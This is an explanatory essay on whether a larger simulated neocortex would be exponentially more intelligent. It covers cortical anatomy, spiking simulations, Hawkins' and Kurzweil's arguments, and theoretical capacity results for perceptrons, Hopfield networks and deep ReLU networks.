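# Does Intelligence Grow with the Size of a Simulated Cortex?

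## Cortex, simulation and the meaning of "exponential"

Some forecasters argue that once engineers can simulate a human neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain, they will be able to simulate a larger and far more intelligent one. In the strongest version of the argument, intelligence grows exponentially with the size of the cortex, meaning that each equal increase in size multiplies intelligence by the same factor.

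Testing whether intelligence grows with the size of a simulated cortex requires some knowledge of anatomy, some idea of what a simulation computes, and a strict definition of "exponential", which people often use to mean any fast growth.

### The cortical sheet

Only mammals have a neocortex ("cortex" for short). It takes part in perception, planning and language. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) puts its share of the human brain at 75 to 84% by mass or volume. The cortex is a sheet only a few millimetres thick, which anatomists usually divide into six layers by the size, shape and density of the cells. Its thickness varies little between species, but its surface area is about 10,000 times as large in the largest whales as in shrews. Larger cortices are therefore mostly wider, and they are often folded to fit inside the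 skull.

The usual count for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, of which 16 billion, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, as *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the 86 billion to a study of four male brains, which supports only an average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same method, found 61 to 73 billion. Counts for the cortex alone vary even more. In each of three studies, the highest individual count was at least double the lowest, so "one human cortex" is an imprecise unit of size.

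Neurons pass signals to one another at synapses. Experience can change the strength of a synapse, and this change, called plasticity, is how a brain learns. Mahon cites about 4,850 synapses per neuron in one region of the human temporal lobe, compared with about 2,160 in macaques. Another method, which extrapolates from the density of the small spines where synapses form, gives around 20,000 for one type of human neuron. Because learning alters the synapses, a count of neurons leaves out most of what distinguishes an educated brain from an uneducated one.

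The idea that engineers could enlarge a cortex by repetition rests largely on the cortical column. In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle found that neurons stacked vertically in a cat's cortex responded to the same kind of touch, and he proposed that columns about half a millimetre wide were the cortex's repeating unit. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, argue that the column has persistently failed as a repeating unit. No borders between columns are visible under a microscope, many cortical areas do not respond in columns, and 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lack the columns that sort input from the two eyes. Some neuroscientists prefer to speak of a "canonical microcircuit", a typical pattern of wiring between kinds of neurons, with no fixed edges. Whether all mammals share it is an open question. Engineers could also enlarge a cortex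 by extending a wiring pattern, but they would have no natural unit to count.

### What a simulation calculates

Large cortical simulations typically use a very simple model neuron, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron. The textbook chapter EPFL's *Integrate-And-Fire Models* gives its equation:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I

Here u is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, u_rest is its value without input, I is the incoming current and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ, around 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron, sets how quickly voltage leaks away. The leak pulls u back towards u_rest, and the input pushes it away. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and u drops to a reset value. The model includes the timing of the spike but not its shape.

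A computer advances all the neurons together in small steps of time. *Topological Origin of the Diversity of Timescales in Recurrent Neural Circuits* (2026), a study of such networks, gives a typical order of work within one step:

1. Move every voltage forward. With a step of 0.1 milliseconds and τ at 10, the leak removes about 1% of the distance from rest, and the input current adds its share.
2. Let the input currents decay by a fixed factor.
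3. Compare each voltage with the threshold. A neuron that has reached it spikes, resets and stays silent for a short while.
4. Deliver the spikes that left other neurons one transmission delay ago. Each one changes the target's input current by the strength of the synapse it crosses.

Ten thousand rounds of this make one second of simulated time. Nothing in the loop refers to seeing or reasoning. The network's abilities depend on its wiring and synapse strengths, so it matters a great deal where those come from.

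Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons of this type, 16 billion of them cortical, with 100 trillion synapses. They drew the synaptic strengths at random from a normal distribution and kept them fixed. They left out plasticity because biologists know too little to set its parameters across a whole brain, so the simulation has learned nothing despite its human size. *Constructive community race* (2025) describes a much smaller, widely used model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, with about 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. The model reproduces the irregular firing of real tissue, but its components are simple and it explains little beyond such basic features.

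An emulation is a much more demanding kind of simulation, faithful enough to one particular brain to reproduce its behaviour and abilities. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) require that it produce the brain's outputs through the same internal causes. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. They reserve "simulation" for models that match a system's outputs without necessarily matching its inner workings. Many neuroscientists use the word more loosely, for any computer model that calculates the activity of many connected neurons, whether or not it can do anything useful. CerebroSim is a simulation in this looser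 sense.

A brain model's size is separate from its fidelity. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven scales, including the share of neurons modeled, the accuracy of the connections, and plasticity. CerebroSim would score high on the share of neurons and at the very bottom on plasticity.

The units in a trained artificial neural network are usually all of one type, and most such networks have no spikes. The network's parameters, adjustable numbers roughly comparable to synapse strengths, start out more or less random. A training algorithm then changes them repeatedly to reduce the network's errors on examples, and the network acquires abilities this way without resembling any particular brain.

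The forecast therefore needs more than a simulation in the loose sense. Anyone with enough hardware could define a random network ten times the size of CerebroSim, but they would have no reason to expect it to think. An emulation isn't enough by itself either. It takes its synapse strengths from an existing brain, and there is no human brain with a double-sized cortex to scan, so the added part would have to learn.

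### Ways to make a cortex larger

The simplest way to enlarge a cortex is to widen the sheet by adding columns, or more of the same local circuit. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* attributes the growth of the human cortex to such an increase. The inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly spoke of extending the neocortex beyond "just 300 million pattern recognizers" in Fortune's *can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013).

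A designer could instead add areas, which are patches of cortex with their own cell structure and function. Mahon counts about 10 to 15 in small-brained mammals and close to 200 in humans. Or the designer could add levels of hierarchy, so that new areas receive the output of the current highest ones. In vision, an early area called V1 registers the wavelength of light and the orientation of edges, and a later one, V4, registers colours and complex shapes. But Haueis and Margulies point out that some researchers use "higher" to mean that an area has more influence on the rest of the network. V4 is midway up the visual hierarchy in the usual sense, but near the top of the whole brain when areas are ranked by influence. A designer who plans to "add a level" has to specify which sense is meant.

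Finally, each neuron could have more synapses, with no new neurons at all.

If N is the number of neurons and M the number of synapses on each, the chance that any two neurons connect is roughly M/N. If N doubles and M stays the same, that chance halves. Real brains only partly compensate. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* calculates that in primates the chance falls as cortical volume to the power −0.76, so when volume doubles, the chance drops to about 59% of what it was. Long-range wiring, however, grows faster than the circuits it joins. According to *Evolution of the human brain*, humans have three times as many cortical processing units as rhesus monkeys and six times as many insulated nerve fibres.

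The cellular makeup of cortex also differs between species. *Of mice and men* found about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre in human temporal cortex, compared with 137,600 in the mouse, and inhibitory neurons made up 30% of the human cells but only 12% of the mouse's. A programmer could enlarge a cortex purely by repeating its parts, but evolution also changed its composition, so comparing species cannot isolate the effect of repetition.

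Extra hardware can be used to run a simulated cortex faster or to simulate a larger one, and forecasters should specify which they assume. When Feng and colleagues moved the same whole-brain model from 4,608 computing nodes to 18,432, it ran nearly four times as fast but stayed the same size. In other runs they enlarged the model along with the machine, and the time per run stayed roughly level.

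Copying a cortex is also different from enlarging it. Two copies have twice the neurons, but no synapses connect them, so they can cooperate only by exchanging messages, as two people do. A thousand fast copies of a good engineer might do an enormous amount of engineering, but that would not show what a single cortex a thousand times larger could do.

### Four growth curves

Suppose some score for ability exists, and set it at 1 for a cortex of human size. Let s be the size of a larger cortex, measured in human cortices. Four kinds of returns to size are worth telling apart:

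- With **logarithmic** returns, each doubling of size adds the same fixed amount of ability.
- With **linear** returns, each added unit of size adds the same amount.
- Under a **power law**, each doubling of size multiplies ability by the same factor. An exponent below 1 means diminishing returns and an exponent above 1 means increasing ones.
- With **exponential** returns, each added unit of size multiplies ability by the same factor.

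| Returns to size | Formula | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 + log₂ s | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Power law, exponent ½ | s^½ | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Linear | s | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Power law, exponent 2 | s² | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Exponential | 2^(s−1) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 |

With these arbitrary constants, the logarithmic, linear and exponential curves all give exactly 2 at double size. Someone who knew only that doubling the cortex doubled ability could not tell which curve applied, and their estimate for a cortex eight times human size could be anywhere from 4 to 128 times human ability.

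Exponential growth can also start slowly. At s = 4, the curve that doubles with each added cortex is still below the power law with exponent 2. If each added human cortex raised ability by 10% instead of doubling it, returns would still be exponential, but ability at s = 8 would be only 1.95, well below the linear curve. It would not pass that curve until the cortex was about 40 times human size. Nor does a steep rise between two sizes prove that growth is exponential.

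### Exponential in time, exponential in size

Computing power has grown exponentially over time for decades, and it is tempting to carry the word over to intelligence. Suppose that size and ability both grow exponentially with time t, at rates g and h:

S = S₀ · e^(gt)  and  A = A₀ · e^(ht)

Solving the left-hand equation for time gives t = ln(S/S₀)/g. Putting this into the other one gives

A = A₀ · (S/S₀)^(h/g)

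which is a power law in size, with exponent h/g. If size doubles every year and ability every two years, the exponent is ½. After six years the system is 64 times as large and 8 times as able, and each further doubling of ability takes a fourfold increase in size. Both graphs against time look explosive, while the returns to size diminish throughout.

If returns to size were exponential and the cortex doubled in size each year, ability would grow faster than exponentially over time. Under the returns in the bottom row of the table, ability would start at 1 and rise to 2, 8, 128 and, in the fourth year, 32,768. The yearly growth factor would rise from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256. So if size and ability both grow exponentially over time, that is evidence against exponential returns to size. With logarithmic returns, the same yearly doubling would add one point of ability a year.

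The algebra also rests on the assumption that all of the growth in ability came from size. If better designs or more training raised ability over the same years, the exponent h/g overstates the effect of size.

### Scores for people, animals and machines

All of this requires a number for ability. Intelligence has no natural unit, so researchers use different numbers for different subjects. An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about 2% of people score above 130. The score is closer to a ranking than a quantity, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70.

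Researchers test animal intelligence with task batteries. They give several species the same problems, such as finding hidden food or reaching around a transparent barrier, and compare how often each succeeds. An animal's eyesight, limbs and interest in the reward all affect the result.

Developers test machines on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems usually scored by the percentage answered correctly. A system that scores 60% cannot double its score, however large it becomes.

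## The argument that a larger simulated cortex would be far more intelligent

Jeff Hawkins and Ray Kurzweil, both engineers, have argued at length for a larger artificial cortex. Each starts from a theory of what the cortex does and reasons about what more of it would do, rather than relying on scores like these.

### Hawkins: a larger memory

*On Intelligence* (Hawkins and Blakeslee, 2004) describes the neocortex as a memory that makes predictions. It stores patterns from the senses, recalls them when something similar happens, and so anticipates what comes next. A rat that has run through a maze remembers which turn led to the cheese, while a lizard, which has no neocortex, may have to search the maze afresh each time. On this theory, a larger cortex is a larger memory and can predict more of the world.

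Hawkins and Blakeslee's chapter on future machines lists what has kept brains small. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and the brain uses around 20% of the oxygen a person breathes despite making up only about 2% of the body's weight. Neurons are also slow. Silicon has none of these problems, so engineers could build a memory of any size. Hawkins and Blakeslee expect the effect to depend on where the extra capacity goes. More levels in the hierarchy would bring deeper understanding, because the machine could see higher-order patterns. Larger regions at the existing levels would let it remember more detail or perceive more sharply, much as blind people often have a finer sense of touch. The machine could also have new senses. Weather stations placed fifty miles apart across a continent could serve as its retina, and its cortex could learn to recognise storms as people recognise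 objects.

Of these changes, only the added depth is clearly a gain in intelligence in the usual sense. Finer detail is more like better eyesight. The book also treats speed separately from capacity. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person could read whole libraries in minutes, but it would come away with the same understanding as the person.

Hawkins and Blakeslee concede that a very large system might become "too cluttered to be useful", or fail as it neared some theoretical limit. They doubt that the human brain is close to such a limit, because it grew large only recently and nothing suggests it has settled at a maximum. This argument is weaker than it looks. If childbirth and energy supply kept the brain from growing larger, as they argue, its present size doesn't show whether the limit for a memory system is just above human size or a million times larger.

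They also offer Einstein and savants as signs of what artificial brains could do. They assume that Einstein's ability came largely from physical differences between his brain and a typical one, and that engineers could build those differences into an artificial brain. But these are examples of unusual brains, not larger ones, so at most they show that a cortex can improve a great deal without growing.

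The book does not treat size as sufficient either. Hawkins and Blakeslee write that humans became smart by adding many more elements of a common cortical algorithm, but that there is more to it than "bigger is better". The human cortex has also taken over most of the control of movement from older parts of the brain. A rat with a damaged motor cortex may show no obvious deficit, whereas a person with similar damage is paralysed. Dolphins have a large neocortex but behave nothing like humans. Hawkins and Blakeslee suggest this is because a dolphin's cortex has less influence over what the animal does.

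### Kurzweil: more pattern recognizers

Kurzweil divides the cortex into modules that each learn one pattern. In the Fortune interview, he estimates that a module has roughly 100 neurons and that the cortex has about 300 million modules. That would make 30 billion cortical neurons, nearly twice the usual count of 16 billion, so his numbers are rough at best.

In the TED talk *Get Ready for Hybrid Thinking* (2014), Kurzweil describes the modules as working in a hierarchy. Some respond only to the crossbar of a capital A. Their output goes to modules that recognise the whole letter, and from there to modules that recognise the word "apple". Signals also travel downwards. Once the "apple" module has received A-P-P-L, it lowers the threshold of the modules for E so that they can recognise even a badly written E. Several levels higher, a module might combine a voice, a fabric and a perfume to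 recognise that his wife has entered the room. Ten levels above that are modules for irony and beauty. He thinks the complexity lies in the hierarchy beneath these top modules, which are themselves no more complicated than the ones that detect crossbars.

On Kurzweil's account, the number of modules therefore limits what a person can think. He told Fortune that adults have filled their cortex and have to forget things before they can learn much that is new. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he says people don't get smarter because the size of the brain is limited. He proposes connecting the brain to artificial cortex running in data centres. In *How to Make a Mind* (2013), an excerpt from his book *How to Create a Mind*, he promises "no natural limits" once this happens, because people could use billions or trillions of recognizers, as many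 as they needed and the hardware of the day could supply.

Kurzweil argues from precedent that the extra modules would matter. The large human forehead made room for more frontal cortex than other primates have and, he argues, for more levels of hierarchy. Language, art and science followed. In a talk for the website Big Think, he asks what qualitative leap another quantitative increase might bring.

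The precedent is a single increase in size, which is not enough to show how intelligence grows with size. It also doesn't isolate the effect of size, since on Hawkins and Blakeslee's account the wiring changed too. Kurzweil gives no figure for how many recognizers an extra level requires. If every recognizer drew on ten below it and shared them with no other, each new level at the top would require about ten times as many recognizers in total, and a thousandfold larger cortex would gain only three levels. But real hierarchies share their parts, since the same recognizer for the letter A is used in thousands of words, so a new level may need far fewer. The number of levels that extra recognizers would add depends heavily on how much sharing there is.

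Kurzweil says an artificial cortex would have to be educated, a condition that popular versions of the argument tend to omit. In *How to Make a Mind* he writes that a hierarchical system, biological or digital, can learn only one or two levels at a time, preferably one. He would start with networks already trained to recognise speech, print and the structure of language. The system would then read the same documents repeatedly, gaining roughly one conceptual level with each reading. Once one digital cortex had learned something, it could pass the knowledge to all the others immediately. But somebody would still have to train the first one, and a cortex with more levels than any human's would need lessons for levels no human has reached.

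Kurzweil would use some of the added capacity to store many copies of common patterns, to make recognition reliable. He would also add parts that the human cortex lacks, one to scan continually for inconsistent beliefs and another to search distant fields for answers to open questions. If such a machine outperformed people, its size would be only one of several possible reasons.

### Where the word "exponential" comes from

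Hawkins and Blakeslee do not give a curve of intelligence against cortical size. When they write about exponential growth, they mean technologies such as memory chips and hard disks, which have improved exponentially while batteries and motors have not.

Kurzweil's exponential is also a curve over time. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he plots the computing power that one dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, from 1939 to 2023. He puts the doubling time at about sixteen months and calculates that a dollar came to buy some 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. He contrasts this with the evolution of the brain, which added about a cubic inch of tissue every 100,000 years. Both are rates of hardware growth. In Time's *10 Questions for Ray Kurzweil*, he illustrates exponential growth by comparing thirty linear steps, which lead to 30, with thirty successive doublings over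 time, which lead to a billion.

The phrase "exponentially greater ability" comes from the editor's introduction to Kurzweil's short video talk, *Your Brain in the Cloud*. In the talk, Kurzweil mentions only quantities, with 300 million recognizers now and another billion on demand.

Kurzweil's most explicit statements about intelligence are predictions of how many times it will multiply. *The Singularity is Nearer* forecasts that people will merge with AI and gain "millions of times" the computational power that biology gave them. It predicts that during the 2030s the artificial part of the mind will come to provide thousands of times more cognitive capacity than the biological part, and that layers of virtual neurons will later expand human intelligence "millions-fold". In an interview transcribed under the title *Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he rejects the idea that AI will improve itself explosively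 in a fraction of a second, but expects exponential progress towards a millionfold expansion by 2045.

Taken literally, a millionfold increase in computing that brings a millionfold increase in intelligence is a linear return. If the return were exponential, with each added human cortex doubling ability, a cortex a million times human size would have an ability score with about 300,000 digits, and Kurzweil forecasts nothing like that.

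Kurzweil had earlier spoken of a billionfold increase. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation from his 2005 book. He put the capacity of all living human brains at around 10²⁶ calculations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. The world would be spending at least a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times that amount, so the machines built each year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Kurzweil applies the billionfold figure to the overall intelligence of the "human/machine civilization". That is a total across many people and machines, so it does not describe what one enlarged cortex could do.

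The calculation measures intelligence in calculations per second, so returns to computing power are linear by definition and there is nothing to test. Kurzweil does not strictly equate the two. As AI Impacts notes, in the same book he calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and treats the software of intelligence as even more critical. He expected neuroscientists to supply that software by studying the brain, and he thought their understanding of it was also growing exponentially over time.

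### The argument in four premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. The cortex is one basic circuit repeated many times, so engineers who can simulate a human cortex already have the parts for a larger one.
2. The limits that stopped the human cortex from growing are biological, and a simulation escapes them.
3. With suitable training, more copies of the circuit give more ability.
4. Returns do not diminish as the cortex grows. In the strongest version, they are exponential.

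The first three support only the conclusion that a larger cortex would be more intelligent. The claim that it would be far more intelligent depends on the fourth. If doubling the size of a human cortex raised ability from 1 to 2, a cortex a million times human size would score about 21 under logarithmic returns and a million under linear returns. Hawkins and Blakeslee leave the matter open by allowing for clutter and theoretical limits, while Kurzweil simply multiplies, which treats returns as linear.

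Dean, Corrado and Shlens, three researchers at Google, give a more careful version of the argument in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (2012). They defend two hypotheses that correspond roughly to the premises about the repeated circuit and about ability. The "single algorithm" hypothesis is that one procedure underlies all or most of what the cortex computes. The "scalable cortex" hypothesis is that enlarging the design of other primates' brains, perhaps by different factors in different areas, can explain much or all of the mental difference between those primates and humans. They suggest that more copies of the circuit could provide a larger working memory and allow deeper recursion, the nesting of one idea inside another, which would help with language, abstraction and social life. They accept both hypotheses with qualifications and do not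 propose a curve relating intelligence to cortex size.

A simulated cortex doesn't have to fit inside a skull, but as in a biological one, each neuron connects to a smaller share of the others as the network grows, unless synapses are added faster than neurons. Keeping that share constant while doubling the neurons would require four times as many synapses. The cortical simulations run so far show how much hardware is needed in practice.

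Evidence on whether more copies give more ability comes from comparisons between species, the growth of the human brain, differences between people, and trained artificial networks. In a footnote, Dean and colleagues mention a case that doesn't fit the argument well. Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga points out that each half then has effectively half the usual number of cortical neurons to work with, yet the patients' scores on standard intelligence tests don't fall. This is weak evidence about brains that grow to half the normal size, because the two halves had years to learn together before the operation. But it does show that test scores need not fall in proportion to the number of connected neurons.

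The claim that returns do not diminish is the hardest to test, because testing it requires measurements over a wide range of sizes, with design and training held as constant as possible. Mathematical theory and artificial networks come closest to meeting these conditions. Animal brains also cover a wide range of sizes, but they differ in many other ways.

### Is the cortex one repeated circuit?

Anatomists can directly test the premise that the cortex repeats the same circuit. The premise comes mainly from a 1978 paper by Vernon Mountcastle, who discovered the cortical column. Anatomists had spent decades cataloguing differences between cortical areas, but Mountcastle was more struck by the similarities. The same layers, cell types and connections recur throughout the cortex, so he proposed that every area performs the same basic operation. On this view, a visual area is visual because of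 what it connects to, and even the small structural differences between areas result from their different connections.

Haueis and Margulies found that the case for the column as an anatomical unit has since become weak, but the proposal does not depend on columns, because areas could run the same procedure on a continuous sheet with no boundaries between units. Experiments that send one sense's signals to another sense's cortex test the proposal better than the existence of columns does.

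Dean and colleagues describe one such experiment, in which von Melchner and colleagues rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the relay station that normally serves hearing, and cut off its usual input from the ears. The auditory cortex then developed neurons that responded to the orientation of edges and the direction of movement, along with an orderly map of the retina. The ferrets could use this cortex to perform visual tasks. Hawkins and Blakeslee cite another experiment, in which scientists transplanted pieces of visual cortex in newborn rats to a region that normally handles touch, and the tissue came to process touch.

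The tissue is very flexible, but perhaps not fully interchangeable. In the rewired ferrets, the preferences for edge orientation formed a less orderly pattern than in normal visual cortex, possibly because the tissue kept a bias from its auditory origins. The experiments also cover only part of the cortex. One group whose work Dean and colleagues discuss found that several existing learning algorithms produce similar responses, but claimed a common procedure only for the primary sensory areas, where signals from the senses first arrive. Dean and colleagues call this a weaker form of the general hypothesis, though perhaps a necessary one. The areas used for planning and language, which a forecaster would most want to enlarge, may need a more sophisticated kind of inference.

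In *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning*, the mathematician David Mumford (2020) gives a different argument for uniformity, which is that the same design works over a wide range of sizes. He observes that the cortex goes from about 13 million neurons in a mouse to about 16 billion in a human, a factor of roughly 1,200, "with hardly any changes at all". This surprises him because people who enlarge a company or an institution that much usually have to reorganise it. He sees a similar pattern in artificial networks, which engineers had enlarged from a dozen adjustable weights to 175 billion while training them in much the same way. He allows some exceptions: the large human prefrontal lobe, a few peculiar cells called von Economo neurons, and whales, whose cortex has simpler layers.

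Mumford is right about the general plan of the cortex, but "hardly any changes" is too strong a claim about its cells. *Of mice and men* measured a lower density of neurons in human cortex and a larger share of inhibitory ones, and a large cortex may need these adjustments to work. If so, an engineer who went well beyond human size might need further adjustments, and no animal could show what they are. Mumford's observation also concerns whether the design keeps working as it grows, not how much ability each enlargement adds.

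*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) argues that AI developers are wrong to use one repeated design for every task, and cites a century of anatomy as evidence that the cortex is not uniform. In 1909 Korbinian Brodmann divided the cortex into areas by the density, type and layering of their cells. Later anatomists redrew many of his borders, but the modern Julich-Brain atlas, which locates borders by measurement instead of by eye, still shows distinct areas. Their borders vary from person to person but are regular enough to compare. The differences between areas often seem to suit what each area does. Primary visual cortex has a dense fourth layer, where input arrives, while an area that responds to motion has thick fifth and sixth layers, which send signals over long distances.

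Mountcastle's supporters knew about such differences. Hawkins and Blakeslee list variations in thickness, cell density, cell types and synapse density, and add that primary visual cortex has extra divisions in one of its layers. The two sides mostly disagree about what the variations mean, and anatomy alone can't settle that. Seol concedes that a border between areas does not reveal an algorithm, and describes a study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to an old microprocessor with about 3,510 transistors. Engineers already knew the chip's wiring and workings completely, but the methods did not recover how it worked. For example, disabling certain transistors stopped one video game and left another running, because only the first game used the general operations they performed. This made the transistors look specialised for the first game.

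Seol uses the chip to argue that researchers need a theory of what each structure is for. But the lesson applies to both sides of the dispute, because two areas may run the same procedure or different ones whether or not they look alike.

The evidence fits a cortex whose areas share one general plan, with variations. They have the same six layers, most of the same cell types and much the same capacity to learn, but their proportions and connections differ. This makes a larger cortex plausible, since evolution seems to have enlarged the same plan many times, but an engineer could not enlarge one simply by copying tissue. The engineer would have to choose which variation to copy and what to connect it to. More tissue of the kind found in primary visual cortex, for example, might only sharpen the machine's eyesight. The rewired ferret cortex learned to see because a working eye supplied it with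 signals. A new level added above the highest human ones would have no such input, and would have to learn from whatever the levels below it could already represent.

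## What theory predicts when a network is enlarged

Even if the extra tissue is well chosen and connected to something useful, an engineer still needs to know how much more the larger network can do. Mathematicians and physicists can answer this precisely for networks far simpler than a cortex. Whether the growth looks exponential depends heavily on what they count.

### Possible states and usable memories

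The simplest way to get exponential growth is to count firing patterns. Suppose each neuron is either on or off at any moment. Two neurons have four joint states, three have eight, and N neurons have 2^N. Each added neuron doubles the total, so the number of states grows exponentially with network size. A network of about 270 neurons has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

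A network of N two-state neurons has 2^N possible states, but so does a row of N coins, and adding coins doesn't make the row more intelligent. For a state to work as a memory, the network has to reach it at the right time, hold it despite noise and recover it from a partial reminder. Many similar states must therefore lead back to the same memory, so they can't be separate memories. Each state also carries only N bits of information, so doubling the number of neurons squares the number of states but only doubles what each one can record.

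Theorists have worked out the usable capacity of a perceptron, a model of a single neuron. It multiplies each of its N inputs by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no depending on whether the sum is above zero. Suppose it receives P random input patterns, and a coin toss decides the correct answer for each. There are 2^P possible sets of answers. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of them that some choice of weights can produce:

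2 · [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This comes to exactly half of all the sets when P = 2N, which *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) gives as the definition of the perceptron's capacity. Beyond that point the share falls quickly. A perceptron with 10 inputs can learn half of the possible answer sets for 20 patterns, but only 3% of those for 30. With 100 inputs and 300 patterns, the share is below one in a hundred million.

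The Hopfield network, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982, is a model of memory. Every neuron connects to every other, and each turns on or off according to the weighted sum of the signals it receives. To store a pattern, the designer strengthens the connections between neurons that are in the same state in that pattern. A network that starts near a stored pattern then settles into it. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) explain in *Neural networks* that this works for up to about 0.14N random patterns, where N is the number of neurons.

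| | 1,000 neurons or inputs | 2,000 neurons or inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Possible on-off states | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10⁶⁰² |
| Patterns a perceptron can learn | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| The same, with weights limited to +1 or −1 | 830 | 1,660 |
| Patterns a Hopfield network can store | 140 | 280 |

Doubling the size squares the number of states but only doubles the usable capacity.

Better connection strengths would raise the Hopfield figure, but it would still grow linearly with the number of neurons. Every neuron has to give the right output for every stored pattern, so Gabrié and colleagues reduce the problem to the capacity of one perceptron and find that a network of N neurons can hold at most 2N patterns. This limit depends on the number of inputs per neuron, which in a Hopfield network is nearly the same as the number of neurons.

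A cortex is much more sparsely connected. If an engineer doubles its neurons and leaves each with M synapses, then by the same argument the network can still store at most about 2M random patterns, though each is twice as large. The engineer could instead split the network into two halves that store different memories. In both cases the total information stored doubles, in proportion to the number of synapses.

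Information per synapse is probably the fairest measure here. A Hopfield network of 1,000 neurons stores about 140 patterns of 1,000 bits each in roughly a million synapses, or 0.14 bits per synapse. According to *The storage capacity of Potts models for semantic memory retrieval*, it is widely believed but unproved that memories of this general type can store at most a fraction of a bit per synapse.

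Some newer designs hold far more patterns. In the "dense associative memory" of *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020), neurons can interact in threes instead of pairs. The network then needs a separate connection strength for every trio, and a thousand neurons form about 166 million trios, compared with half a million pairs. These three-way connections are difficult, though not impossible, to build from biological synapses. Gabrié and colleagues note that the capacity of some models in this family grows exponentially with N.

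But N leaves out the extra "hidden" neurons that versions closer to biology use to link the neurons that display a memory. According to *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026), the number of memories earlier versions could store grew at most in proportion to the number of hidden neurons. The 2026 design removes that limit by letting each hidden neuron take part in many memories. Every on-off combination of hidden neurons becomes a stable memory, so ten hidden neurons give 1,024 memories and twenty give about a million.

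This capacity is exponential, but only for memories that have a lot in common. Twenty hidden neurons joined to 1,000 visible ones have 20,000 connections, far too few to specify a million unrelated patterns of 1,000 bits each. The memories have to share parts, much as twenty optional toppings allow about a million different pizzas. A mind could make good use of such combinations, but it would not have learned a million separate facts.

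### What extra layers can do

Theorems about depth, the number of layers a signal passes through, support the exponential claim better than state counting does. Most concern networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces, and the number of pieces is one measure of how complicated the function is.

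Two ReLUs can draw a tent over the numbers from 0 to 1. The line rises from 0 to 1 by the midpoint and falls back to 0:

m(x) = 2x for x ≤ ½, and m(x) = 2 − 2x for x > ½

If the output goes into a second copy of the same circuit, the result has two peaks and four straight pieces. A third copy gives eight pieces, and k copies give 2^k. Units placed side by side in one layer add only one bend each. Ten layers with 20 units in total therefore produce a zigzag of 1,024 pieces, while a single layer would need about a thousand units to do the same. Matching 20 layers with 40 units in total would take about a million units in a single layer.

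Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved that this advantage holds against networks of several layers too, even if they only have to approximate the zigzag. For every whole number k, there is a function that a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes exactly, but on which any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units has an average error of at least 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has about 24,000 units, while a network of 20 layers would need more than a million to get below that error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a tighter version for large k, in which the hard function is the tent applied k² + 2 times.

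The proof also shows that the output of a ReLU network with l layers and m units in total can cross a given level at most about 2(2m/l)^l times along any straight line through its inputs. In a three-layer network, doubling the units multiplies this limit by eight, which is a power law with exponent 3. Adding layers raises the exponent. By this measure, the gain from widening a network follows a power law, and only added depth can make it exponential.

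*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) extends the picture to functions with several inputs, where the straight pieces become flat regions. It compares a layer to folding a sheet of paper. A shape cut through a sheet folded twice appears four times when the sheet is unfolded. Each further layer folds the sheet again, so whatever the last layer computes appears in a number of places that grows exponentially with depth. A network of N units can have at most 2^N regions, the same number that came from counting states, because each region corresponds to one pattern of units being on or off.

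The folding picture also shows that most regions are repeats, so a network with many regions need not hold much knowledge. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a network with few parameters can compute only a narrow class of functions, however complicated each one looks. Telgarsky's tent network, for example, has only a handful of distinct parameters. Telgarsky also proved that a network with p parameters and l layers will almost certainly get at least a quarter of random yes-or-no labels wrong once the number of labels exceeds roughly pl² times a logarithmic factor. Depth lets a small network compute some highly patterned functions that would otherwise need a much larger one, but doesn't let it memorise exponentially many unrelated facts.

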